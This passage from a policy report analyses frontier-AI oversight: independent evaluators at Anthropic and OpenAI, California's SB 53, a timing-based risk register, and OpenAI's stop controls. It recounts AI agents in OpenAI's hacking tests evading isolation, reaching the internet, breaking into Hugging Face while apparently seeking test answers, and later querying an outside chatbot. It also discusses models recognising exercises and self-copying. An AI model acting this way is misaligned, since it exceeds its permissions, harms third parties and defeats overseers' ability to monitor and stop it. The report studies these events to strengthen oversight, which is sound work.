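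An earlier review shows that a careful reader can still find a lot. In May, METR (2026) examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had rated the risk as very low, based partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and that the survey provided little evidence in any case. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other information, including its own tests of the model.

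METR found a different problem in the August report. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two, the threshold in its policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

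"Not yet two" was probably accurate, but it would also be accurate for 1.2. A reader would want to know the actual number, just as people living below the Brumadinho dam would have wanted to know about the 1.09 figure.

### Evaluators inside the companies

METR now has better access. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have workspace and equipment at the company. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

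In November, METR was free to share the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

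That is far better than silent redaction. But the Wirecard problem now applies to METR's review, because METR can check Anthropic's evidence at the source while nobody outside can check METR's reading of it. Anthropic's reason for secrecy is fair, and secrecy may make the world safer here, since publishing a faster way to build AI would probably speed up other developers. A government body with the legal power to see the redacted evidence could check it without making it public.

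Independence is harder to judge. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally, which addresses the most obvious fault at Brumadinho. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time, and the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them.

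Gyges may be too harsh, given how often METR has criticised Anthropic in public. The point about authority is stronger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. SVB's supervisors had legal powers that METR lacks, yet they still left 31 findings open.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but the programme that followed in November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

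Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible assessors, but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

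Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement that lets the evaluators publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work, and this term is worth copying. QinetiQ's involvement made the Nimrod safety case look independently checked. A published list of what QinetiQ had read would have shown that it had read very little.

Working inside a company also lets evaluators examine models before they are finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the attack on Hugging Face as an example, because the danger arose long before there was a final model to test. Testing only the finished model is a bit like testing only one of TSB's data centres, in that the result may be correct, but only for what was tested.

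### OpenAI and California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. It does not require an independent audit, and it largely lets each company choose its own rules.

In September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promised to assign each new model a tier in each risk category. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. It did publish assessments under its older Preparedness Framework, including a "Critical" rating for Astra's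 hacking ability, but the Midas Project points out that the older framework doesn't assess loss of control.

OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with the law. It calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and says the newer document explains how its practices meet specific legal requirements. This may well be how the company works, but it doesn't explain why the tiers are missing. OpenAI may have assigned them privately, in which case the dispute is about publication. The allegation also looks stronger for weapons and cyberattack than for loss of control, where most of the tiers are still exploratory.

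No penalty under SB 53 appears to have followed. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in mid-November over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents, but the front page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, not SB 53. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, assured the public that its experiments were under strict control, missed signs that AI agents had escaped a test environment, and learned of the attack from the victim. The case has barely begun. If the allegations are right, OpenAI made the same mistake as TSB's board, which relied on safeguards that nobody had tested hard enough.

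SB 53 also gives companies an incentive to avoid promising specific ratings, because a company that promises very little probably can't break its promise. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026), identifies the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices California faces in implementing the law. It describes SB 53 as a system in which the state trusts companies to manage their risks and then verifies what they say, and it recommends that California strengthen its evaluators. Finding enough independent people may be difficult. One of the report's authors has since joined Anthropic, and another works at Transluce.

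The table sets these arrangements against the five ways in which the earlier audits failed.

| Earlier failure | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork assumed safety (Nimrod) | METR publicly disputes Anthropic's arguments | They investigate specific questions | A company can comply with a weak framework |
| The certifier depended on the client (Brumadinho) | Anthropic chose METR and controls its access | OpenAI chose them and agreed their scope | The state enforces the law, but requires no outside audit |
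| Nobody confirmed evidence at its source (Wirecard) | Employee-like access since October 2026 | Access within the agreed scope | The public sees the company's summaries |
| Findings stayed open (SVB) | METR can publish but can't order a fix | The same | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| Nobody tested the assurances (TSB) | METR can examine safeguards from inside | Transluce reviews OpenAI's own tests | The law doesn't require proof that safeguards work |

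### What happens to the findings

Even a good evaluation achieves little if the company ignores it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Belfer Center paper by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, collects 1,120 findings from 449 reports that governments, academics and evaluation groups published between March 2023 and August 2026. It classifies 211 as negative findings about a particular model or developer that might indicate a safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met the paper's criteria for a significant risk.

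For 154 of the 179 (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings in some documented way, but only one case involved binding action.

The share of findings that companies ignored could be much lower than 86%. A developer may fix a problem without announcing it or crediting the people who found it, and it has good reason to keep quiet about a flaw that attackers could still use. The Federal Reserve knew which of its findings SVB had not dealt with, but nobody outside a frontier developer can draw up the equivalent list.

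Casper and colleagues think developers would respond more consistently under formal rules for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, like those in transport, medicine and finance. A developer could start voluntarily by publishing what it did about each finding, when it did it, and who checked the repair. SVB's supervisors had a list of that kind, so somebody would also need the power to stop a release while serious findings were open.

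## What would an impact-first risk register look like for a frontier model?

An impact-first register for a frontier model would start by listing the kinds of harm people could not tolerate. It would then record whether anyone could stop each one before it became permanent. The developer would consider likelihood later, when choosing between ways to prevent the harm.

Researchers have already published several parts of such a register. The layout below, its timing test and the label "time to irreversible harm" are this report's own adaptation of the BIA. Every figure in the worked rows is an assumption for illustration.

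### What must not be lost

A bank's business impact analysis starts with services such as payments. A frontier model's risk register could sensibly start with lives, essential services such as hospitals and electricity, and people's ability to correct or withdraw the model. That ability belongs on the list because protecting the other two often depends on it. If a developer finds that its model is helping someone attack hospitals, it needs to be able to change the model or cut off access.

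Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be people outside the company that developed the model, and a traditional BIA gives their losses little weight. A developer using one might well rate an attack that cost hospitals $1 billion as tolerable if its own loss was only $10 million in legal fees. The developer could instead count the harm to everybody, much as British banks now have to count the harm to their customers. But it would still be deciding how much harm other people should put up with, and they would have no say unless a government gave them one.

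Even researchers who study catastrophes can easily overlook harm to outsiders. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes six risks along seven dimensions, including "reach", which is whether the harm spreads beyond the people directly involved. It classes the reach of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as "internalized", meaning that the harm mostly doesn't spread, which is hard to reconcile with a pandemic.

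### Translating the BIA

Two published proposals are especially close to what a developer would need. In one, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, sort loss-of-control scenarios by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' policies concentrate on prevention and neglect what to do when it fails. The paper suggests a public registry of response plans, which builds on the idea of a risk register. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file "if-then" plans that state what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had committed.

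| Business continuity | Register for a frontier model | Closest published idea |
|---|---|---|
| Essential activity | Lives, essential services, the ability to correct or withdraw the model | Developers' definitions of severe harm |
| Harm after an hour, a day, a week | The same, including harm to outsiders | Chin's step-by-step routes from hazard to harm |
| Maximum tolerable period of disruption | Time to irreversible harm | Persistence, from Stix and colleagues |
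| Dependencies | Everything needed to notice and stop the harm | Ordinary BIA guidance |
| Recovery time objective | Longest credible detection, decision and containment times | Mengesha's if-then plans |
| Standby site | A fallback, such as an older model | Ordinary BIA guidance |
| Exercise report | Evidence that the times are right, with its date | Developers' risk reports |
| Owner | A named person for each row | Ordinary risk registers |

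The dependencies column could reveal weaknesses the developer had overlooked. Suppose a developer uses its newest model to read activity logs and flag suspicious accounts. If that model misbehaves and has to be withdrawn, the developer loses its monitoring at the same time. This is the same kind of gap as the bank's slow login system.

Customers can also depend on the model. If hospitals rely on it to sort emergency patients, switching it off itself causes harm, and a manager who knows this will probably hesitate. Keeping an older model on standby would limit that harm and might speed up the decision.

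### The timing test

With those columns filled in, the developer can check each row with one comparison:

detection time + decision time + containment time < time to irreversible harm

The developer should use the longest credible value for each time on the left and the shortest credible value on the right. If the left side is larger, the harm could become permanent before anyone stops it.

An impact-first register would measure time from the start of an incident, even if nobody has noticed it yet. This is a big change from ordinary continuity planning. A bank usually knows within minutes that payments have stopped, so its planners can concentrate on recovery. But a developer might not find out for weeks that someone is misusing its model, and detection could easily take longer than the rest of the response.

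The three worst-case times are added together because one event can lengthen all of them. A holiday weekend, for example, can delay the analyst who reads the alerts, the executive who makes the decision and the engineer who carries it out. If the times were independent, they would seldom all be at their longest in the same incident, and the sum might be too pessimistic.

Someone also has to decide what counts as "credible", which requires a judgement about likelihood, much as it does when British officials choose a reasonable worst-case scenario. This judgement is easier to make than an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe, because the developer can run exercises and measure how long its staff take.

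A single death is irreversible, so each row also has to state which irreversible harm is being timed. For a stolen model, that harm might be losing the ability to withdraw the model, which happens long before anybody is hurt.

Human extinction has no recovery time, and asking how long humanity could tolerate it makes no sense. Stix and colleagues reserve their top class, "Strict" loss of control, for events that are maximally severe and permanent, such as extinction. The half of the BIA that deals with recovery doesn't apply to these risks, and the fallback column stays empty because no standby arrangement would help. The timing test still applies, because there may be a period in which people can stop the process, and the developer needs to know whether it could act within that period. A plan that begins after that period shouldn't count as a control.

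Stix and colleagues' measure of persistence can't be used directly in the test. They plotted 12 scenarios from the literature on scales from 0 to 100, which they call arbitrary, and used economic impact as a proxy. The scores show that one scenario is harder to interrupt than another, but not whether people would have an hour or a month to interrupt it.

Their review also found that definitions of loss of control differ on whether it can be reversed. The EU code of practice does not necessarily treat it as irreversible, while the International AI Safety Report describes a situation with no clear path to regaining control. A developer that adopts the second definition has nothing to put in the containment column, because containment has by definition failed. It would do better to start timing earlier, when a model first gets around its controls and people can still respond.

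### Three worked rows

The columns run down the page here, as they did for the data-centre fire.

| Column | Misuse through a hosted service | Theft of model weights | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A criminal group uses the model to break into hospital networks and lock their computers | An intruder copies the file that contains the model | An AI agent inside the company gets around its controls and reaches outside computers |
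| What could be lost | Patients' lives; hospital services | The ability to withdraw the model | The ability to correct or withdraw the model |
| How harm grows | Preparation for 12 days, then locked computers, then deaths within hours | Nothing visible until the copy is complete | A few machines at first, then more than staff can find |
| Time to irreversible harm | 12 days | 27 minutes | Unknown; 1 day assumed |
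| Dependencies | Monitoring, account records, hospitals' security staff | Storage, network gateway, staff with access | Activity logs, cloud provider, tools that work without the model |
| Detection | 6 days | 12 hours | 30 days |
| Decision | 1 day | 2 hours | 1 day |
| Containment | 2 days | 1 hour | 7 days |
| Total | 9 days | 15 hours | 38 days |
| Fallback | Warn the hospitals | None | Disconnect the research computers; use an older model |
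| Evidence | Exercise with hired attackers, October 2026 | Network test, September 2026 | Past incidents; no full exercise |
| Owner | Head of misuse monitoring | Head of information security | Head of research operations |
| Result | Passes by 3 days | Fails | Fails |

#### Misuse through a hosted service

The developer runs the model on computers it controls, so it can close the group's accounts. The row passes only if the group needs the model until the end. If the group has saved working attack software by day 7, closing its accounts on day 9 achieves little. The developer would then have to rely on its fallback, and the hospitals would have three days to find the intruders.

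If the criminals got past the model's safeguards with a trick that anybody can copy (a "jailbreak"), the developer also has to contain the harm by blocking the trick for every user. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum has proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they provide, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. Those grades could help a developer decide which jailbreaks need the fastest response.

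Unlike a burst pipe, though, criminals adapt to the developer's defenses. If the group learns how the monitoring works, it might spread its requests over 50 accounts. Detection might then take ten days instead of six, which would raise the total to 13 days, and the row would fail. The developer therefore can't rely on a time it has measured only once. Repeated exercises against people who are trying to evade the monitoring would help, and so would keeping the exact times secret. But if the times are secret, outsiders see only a "pass" and a date, which they can't check without an evaluator inside the company.

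The model also changes. If the developer releases a new one that helps the same group finish in four days, the row now fails by five days, even though the monitoring hasn't changed. If the next review isn't due until the following summer, the register could be wrong for months. This rules out annual reviews, but the company can keep the register if it ties each row to a particular model. When it trains a more capable one, the old result expires and someone has to measure again. For example, hired attackers could time how long they take to break into a replica of a hospital network with the new model's help.

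#### Theft of model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. METR lists protecting the weights from unauthorised access as a common element of developers' policies.

The 27-minute figure assumes that the file is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and that the intruder can send out 10 billion bits a second. Copying then takes 1,600 seconds. The company needs up to 15 hours to respond, so even a response ten times faster would come too late.

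Once thieves have a complete copy of the model, the developer can't recall it. They can run it without monitoring and may be able to train away its safeguards. Discovering the theft still lets the company warn governments and likely victims, but it won't restore what this row is supposed to protect. Only measures that work before the copy is complete should count as controls for this row.

Some of those measures give the developer more time to respond. If it limited all outgoing data from those computers to 100 million bits a second, copying would take about 44 hours. The 15-hour response would then be fast enough, at least against an intruder who uses the network. The limit would not slow an employee who walks out with a storage device, so the developer would need a separate row, or at least a separate time, for insiders.

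A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer choose to withdraw the model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists "Stronger safeguards for irreversible release" among ten gaps. In an impact-first register, such a release would need its own row, with no containment time to enter, and the developer would have to complete that row before publishing the weights.

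#### Loss of control

This row has the weakest numbers, but there is some evidence that the early stages can happen. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests, with reduced safeguards, in which models got around the controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

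We can infer little from that incident about how long people would have in a worse one, but it is more useful for the detection column. If California's attorney general is right that OpenAI learned of the attack from the victim, a developer shouldn't assume that its own monitoring will detect an incident first. The 30 days in the table allows time for an outsider to notice.

The one-day limit is a guess, and a developer that can't defend any figure should write "unknown" and treat the row as a failure. But a developer can still work backwards from a guess. If staff have one day, and need two hours to decide and four to disconnect the computers, they must detect the problem within 18 hours. An exercise could test whether the monitoring team can meet that target, though a capable model might recognise the exercise and behave differently.

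The developer can also try to give itself more time. Stix and colleagues recommend limiting an AI system's access and permissions, partly because researchers don't yet understand which capabilities and tendencies would cause a loss of control. An agent that can read one database and write to one folder has fewer ways to cause trouble than one with an administrator's password, but it is also less useful.

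The comparison with business continuity fails for gradual loss of control, which Chin treats as a separate risk. Suppose governments and companies hand more and more decisions to AI systems over 20 years, until nobody could run things without them. There may be no incident to measure time from, no moment when anyone should have raised the alarm, and no single owner. Analysts doing a BIA can identify some of the growing dependence by asking what would happen if the systems were switched off for a week, but they can't apply the timing test without a starting point.

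### If every worst case is catastrophic

All three rows could end in a very large number of deaths, so they would all score 5 on an ordinary impact scale. Ranking them by impact alone would therefore give no basis for deciding which to tackle first.

Other industries make some use of consequence ratings by tying them to required safeguards. The US Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities into hazard categories by the harm an unmitigated release could do. Category 1 covers significant harm beyond the site, Category 2 covers significant harm within the site, and Category 3 covers harm only close to the release. Assessors consider the amount and form of the radioactive material, but give no credit for ventilation or fire-suppression systems that might limit a release.

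An impact-first register would rate a frontier model as if its safeguards were off. Such a rating would have been just as valid during the eleven months when Anthropic's bioweapon filters failed to cover contractors. This approach would also prevent the mistake British officials made when they compared influenza without countermeasures to a new disease with contact tracing.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned US proposal from November, would create a common hazard scale for AI, modelled on nuclear categories and on laboratory biosafety levels for dangerous germs. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would come with mandatory safeguards, which federal examiners inside AI companies would check.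 The agencies would have six months to publish the scale.

This would take the most important judgement away from the company that profits from the model, which partly answers the objection about outsiders. It might also fit within a proposed US regulator. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress that would create a regulator for advanced AI in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

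The nuclear comparison is weaker on measurement. An inspector can find out how many grams of plutonium a building holds, but a capability test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompting may reveal more. The proposal would have agencies test the levels against real incidents, which is sensible for the lower levels, but there are no incidents for the highest. If every leading model ends up in the top category, the scale will determine the minimum safeguards without ranking the models or their risks.

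The timing test separates the rows better. Misuse passes with three days to spare. For both theft and loss of control, the company would have to respond more than 30 times faster to pass, so hiring a few more analysts is unlikely to be enough. The company needs to prevent these incidents or slow them down. The rows that fail should get attention first.

But failing the test can't be the only criterion for top priority, because anyone can invent a catastrophe that happens instantly, and a register that put all of them first would soon be useless. The Frontier Model Forum requires a credible path to harm, which is a reasonable filter as long as "credible" doesn't come to mean "similar to something that has already happened". A short written account of each step in the path would let other people challenge the decision to include or exclude a scenario.

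### Using likelihood to choose between preventive measures

Suppose the developer can afford one new measure against theft this year. It could limit outgoing data, which would stop three quarters of thefts by outside hackers. For the same price, it could require two people to approve any access to the weights, which would stop nine tenths of thefts by insiders. Comparing impacts won't help the developer choose, because hackers and insiders would be stealing the same weights.

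The security team guesses that outsiders have a 4% chance of stealing the weights this year and insiders a 1% chance. Limiting outgoing data is the better choice because it would reduce the total risk by about 3 percentage points, while the two-person rule would reduce it by 0.9 points.

Nobody should have much confidence in the 4% or the 1%. But if both are ten times too high, the reductions become 0.3 and 0.09 points, and the data limit still gives the larger one. It gives the smaller one only if theft by outsiders is less than 1.2 times as likely as theft by insiders, since 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.9. The team can usefully debate that ratio without knowing how likely either theft is or how many people might die afterwards.

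To decide whether the data limit is worth its price, however, or whether the money would do more good if spent on the misuse row, the company also has to consider how likely each harm is and how large it could be. It then faces all the difficulties of estimating tail risks.

Looking at dependencies can sometimes make the choice easier. The theft row lists the network gateway, and an AI agent trying to copy itself to outside computers would probably have to send its weights through the same gateway. A limit on outgoing data could therefore slow both theft and self-copying, so two managers could agree to buy it even if one worries mainly about spies and the other about the model.

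## Could a developer stop or withdraw a model in time?

OpenAI can now stop a research model within 35 seconds of deciding to, but its staff have taken much longer to decide. In July 2026, its AI agents broke into another company's systems two weeks after on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop a test. Withdrawing a public model is harder, because customers may depend on it, and no frontier developer appears to have published an exercise showing that it could withdraw one quickly.

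### What developers publish about stopping

A continuity planner would ask who can withdraw a model, how long it would take, what customers would use instead, and when the developer last tested the plan. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes a separate AI Safety Incident Response Plan, under which staff assess a possible incident, judge its severity, notify the right teams and contain the problem if necessary. But the framework doesn't name anyone who can withdraw a model, set a time limit for withdrawal, identify a fallback for customers or schedule drills. The response plan may cover all of these, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published it.

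OpenAI is clearer about who decides on releases. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign for stronger non-profit control of OpenAI, quotes court testimony that the committee twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and met no resistance. That is encouraging, but delaying a release is much easier than withdrawing a model that people already use.

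In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from 2023, OpenAI promised safety drills and a fast-track process for emergencies. Anthropic promised emergency exercises in its October 2024 policy, including for cases where it would have to restrict access to a model. Google DeepMind's framework focuses on reviews before release, though the company aims to tell governments if a model poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety.

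None of the three companies appears to have published the results of a drill. They may well run drills, but outsiders have to judge the companies mostly by real incidents.

### The Hugging Face incident

The agents that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's hacking tests in July mostly ran on an unreleased research model and were apparently looking for the test answers.

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report. The date Hugging Face cut off the agents comes from Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

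| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the hacking test, but on-call staff advise that stopping it isn't required |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents overload an internal service, and takes the service offline |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume |
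| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

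OpenAI had warning signs more than six weeks before the break-in. But the leaders who handled the outage in early July either didn't know about the agents' message board or didn't realise how much it mattered. Like the bank's login team, the team that had seen the board in May had information the decision-makers needed.

Stopping the test on 27 June might not have been enough either. OpenAI took the affected service offline on 5 July and restarted the tests two days later with new protections, but the agents were back on the internet within about a day. A response plan therefore needs to specify who can order a stop, who can approve a restart, and what evidence that approval requires.

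In its technical report, OpenAI gives a more mixed account than California's attorney general, who alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack from the victim, Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about its own systems on 19 July, but nobody had yet connected it to Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face. It had already replaced two of these credentials and had come across an OpenAI address in its own investigation. Each company had part of the evidence, but Hugging Face had ended the intrusion six days before OpenAI's alert.

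Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to software that uses a language model to pick out real threats from routine security data. The agents spread through its systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI took several more days to shut everything down. It reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work involving that family of research models, but found another version still running on 29 July. A developer can't stop a model quickly if it doesn't know everywhere the model is running.

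### Faster switches and slower decisions

After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold and expanded its monitoring. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

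The new rule for severe alerts is probably the most important change. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the work if they can't. On-call staff would therefore need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it.

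OpenAI also built a central system for tracking and stopping research work. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports a 35-second delay and says that models also stop producing output if the system itself fails. This design is sensible because an agent that disabled the system would also stop itself. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report.

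The switch for stopping a model already works much faster than the people who use it. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person started checking three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the work. These times come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's November publication *Managing frontier AI risk*.

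Two and a half hours is five times the 30 minutes that staff have to rule out a false alarm, but that limit applies only to the most serious category of alert, and they may not have put this one there. It was still much better than in July, when agents had internet access for 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. 日本時事新聞 reports that after the September incident, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of protection.

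OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring would have caught the July activity more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But before making this calculation, its researchers had used lessons from the incident to make a monitor better at spotting the same kinds of behaviour. An exercise with a scenario that the monitoring team hadn't seen would be stronger evidence.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule might have prevented the restart on 7 July, but only if it also covered tests of models, where the July attack began.

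### When customers depend on the model

Most of the disruption from these pauses fell on OpenAI itself, because they affected its research and not its products. If it withdrew a public model, much of the disruption would fall on customers. OpenAI says it already has ways to take a model offline in its public services, 凤凰网 reports, but it doesn't appear to have published how long this would take.

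*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is an early study of how a developer might restrict or withdraw a model after release. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) summarises the options short of shutting the model down, which include blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, and removing a dangerous feature. If criminals are misusing a model's ability to run code, for example, the developer could switch off that ability while a hospital continues to use the model to summarise patients' notes.

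These partial measures work only if the developer knows what is wrong. If the developer suspects that the model itself is deceiving people, it may have to withdraw the model entirely.

Customers' dependence on a model makes that decision harder. Suppose that withdrawing a model for a day costs customers $100 million, and leaving a dangerous model running would cause $10 billion of harm. Withdrawal is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1%, since 1% of $10 billion is $100 million. If customers come to depend on the model so much that withdrawing it costs $500 million, that chance would have to be above 5%. The developer would therefore wait for more evidence, and the harm could become irreversible in the meantime.

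If customers can switch to an older model and avoid 80% of the loss, the cost drops back to $100 million and the required probability to 1%. Such a fallback is therefore also a safety measure, because it lets the developer act on weaker evidence.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and it had the previous version to fall back on. It began restoring that version three days after it had finished releasing the update, and the change took about 24 hours. Users kept their service throughout. That August, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back for paying users within days because many users complained. Even replacing a model with a more capable one can be disruptive, and neither case involved an emergency in a hospital or a bank.

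An older model is also a poor fallback if it has the same flaw, such as vulnerability to the same jailbreak. Customers could move to a rival company's model, but the rival, like a shared standby site, might not have enough capacity for all of them at once.

Customers can do some of this planning themselves. A hospital that uses AI to sort emergency patients should list the model as a dependency in its BIA, give it the same recovery deadline as the emergency department, and find out whether staff can still sort patients without it. It also needs to ask its software suppliers which models they use, since three apparently separate products might all stop when one model does. European financial firms already have a related duty under DORA to have exit strategies for technology suppliers that support critical functions.

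A model can also become unavailable for one task while the service keeps running. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the records of a real attack look much like a request to carry one out. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. It advises other defenders to have such a model checked and ready before an incident. This is good advice for anyone who responds to emergencies, though smaller organisations may struggle to afford the hardware.

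Developers and customers could test their plans together. A developer might move 1% of its customers to an older model for an hour, with their agreement but without telling them the date. If a supposedly harmless switch broke a hospital's software, both sides would find out before a real emergency. Developers would need to be careful, perhaps starting with customers whose work isn't urgent. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers agree with customers in advance that the developer may restrict or withdraw a model, and the same contracts could cover these tests.

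### How soon must a developer report an incident?

The EU code of practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all set deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. The RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
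| EU code | A person's death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |
| RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |

Reporting deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident or, under the EU code, of its model's involvement. If the Hugging Face attack counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI's report would have been due on 25 July, five days after OpenAI made the connection and two weeks after the agents broke in. A developer with poor monitoring could miss an incident for months and still report it on time. These deadlines can help governments warn other companies, but they will rarely help anyone stop a fast-moving incident.

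Many worrying incidents don't have to be reported. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that OpenAI told the EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but Californian officials said it fell below their mandatory threshold. SB 53 generally covers loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the agents had compromised another company's systems without hurting anyone. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, except in tests designed to provoke that behaviour.

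This threshold spares officials from many trivial reports, but it also means they may not hear about near misses. Near misses are especially useful for understanding rare disasters, because there are so few actual ones to study. Aviation investigators, for example, learn a lot from planes that almost collided.

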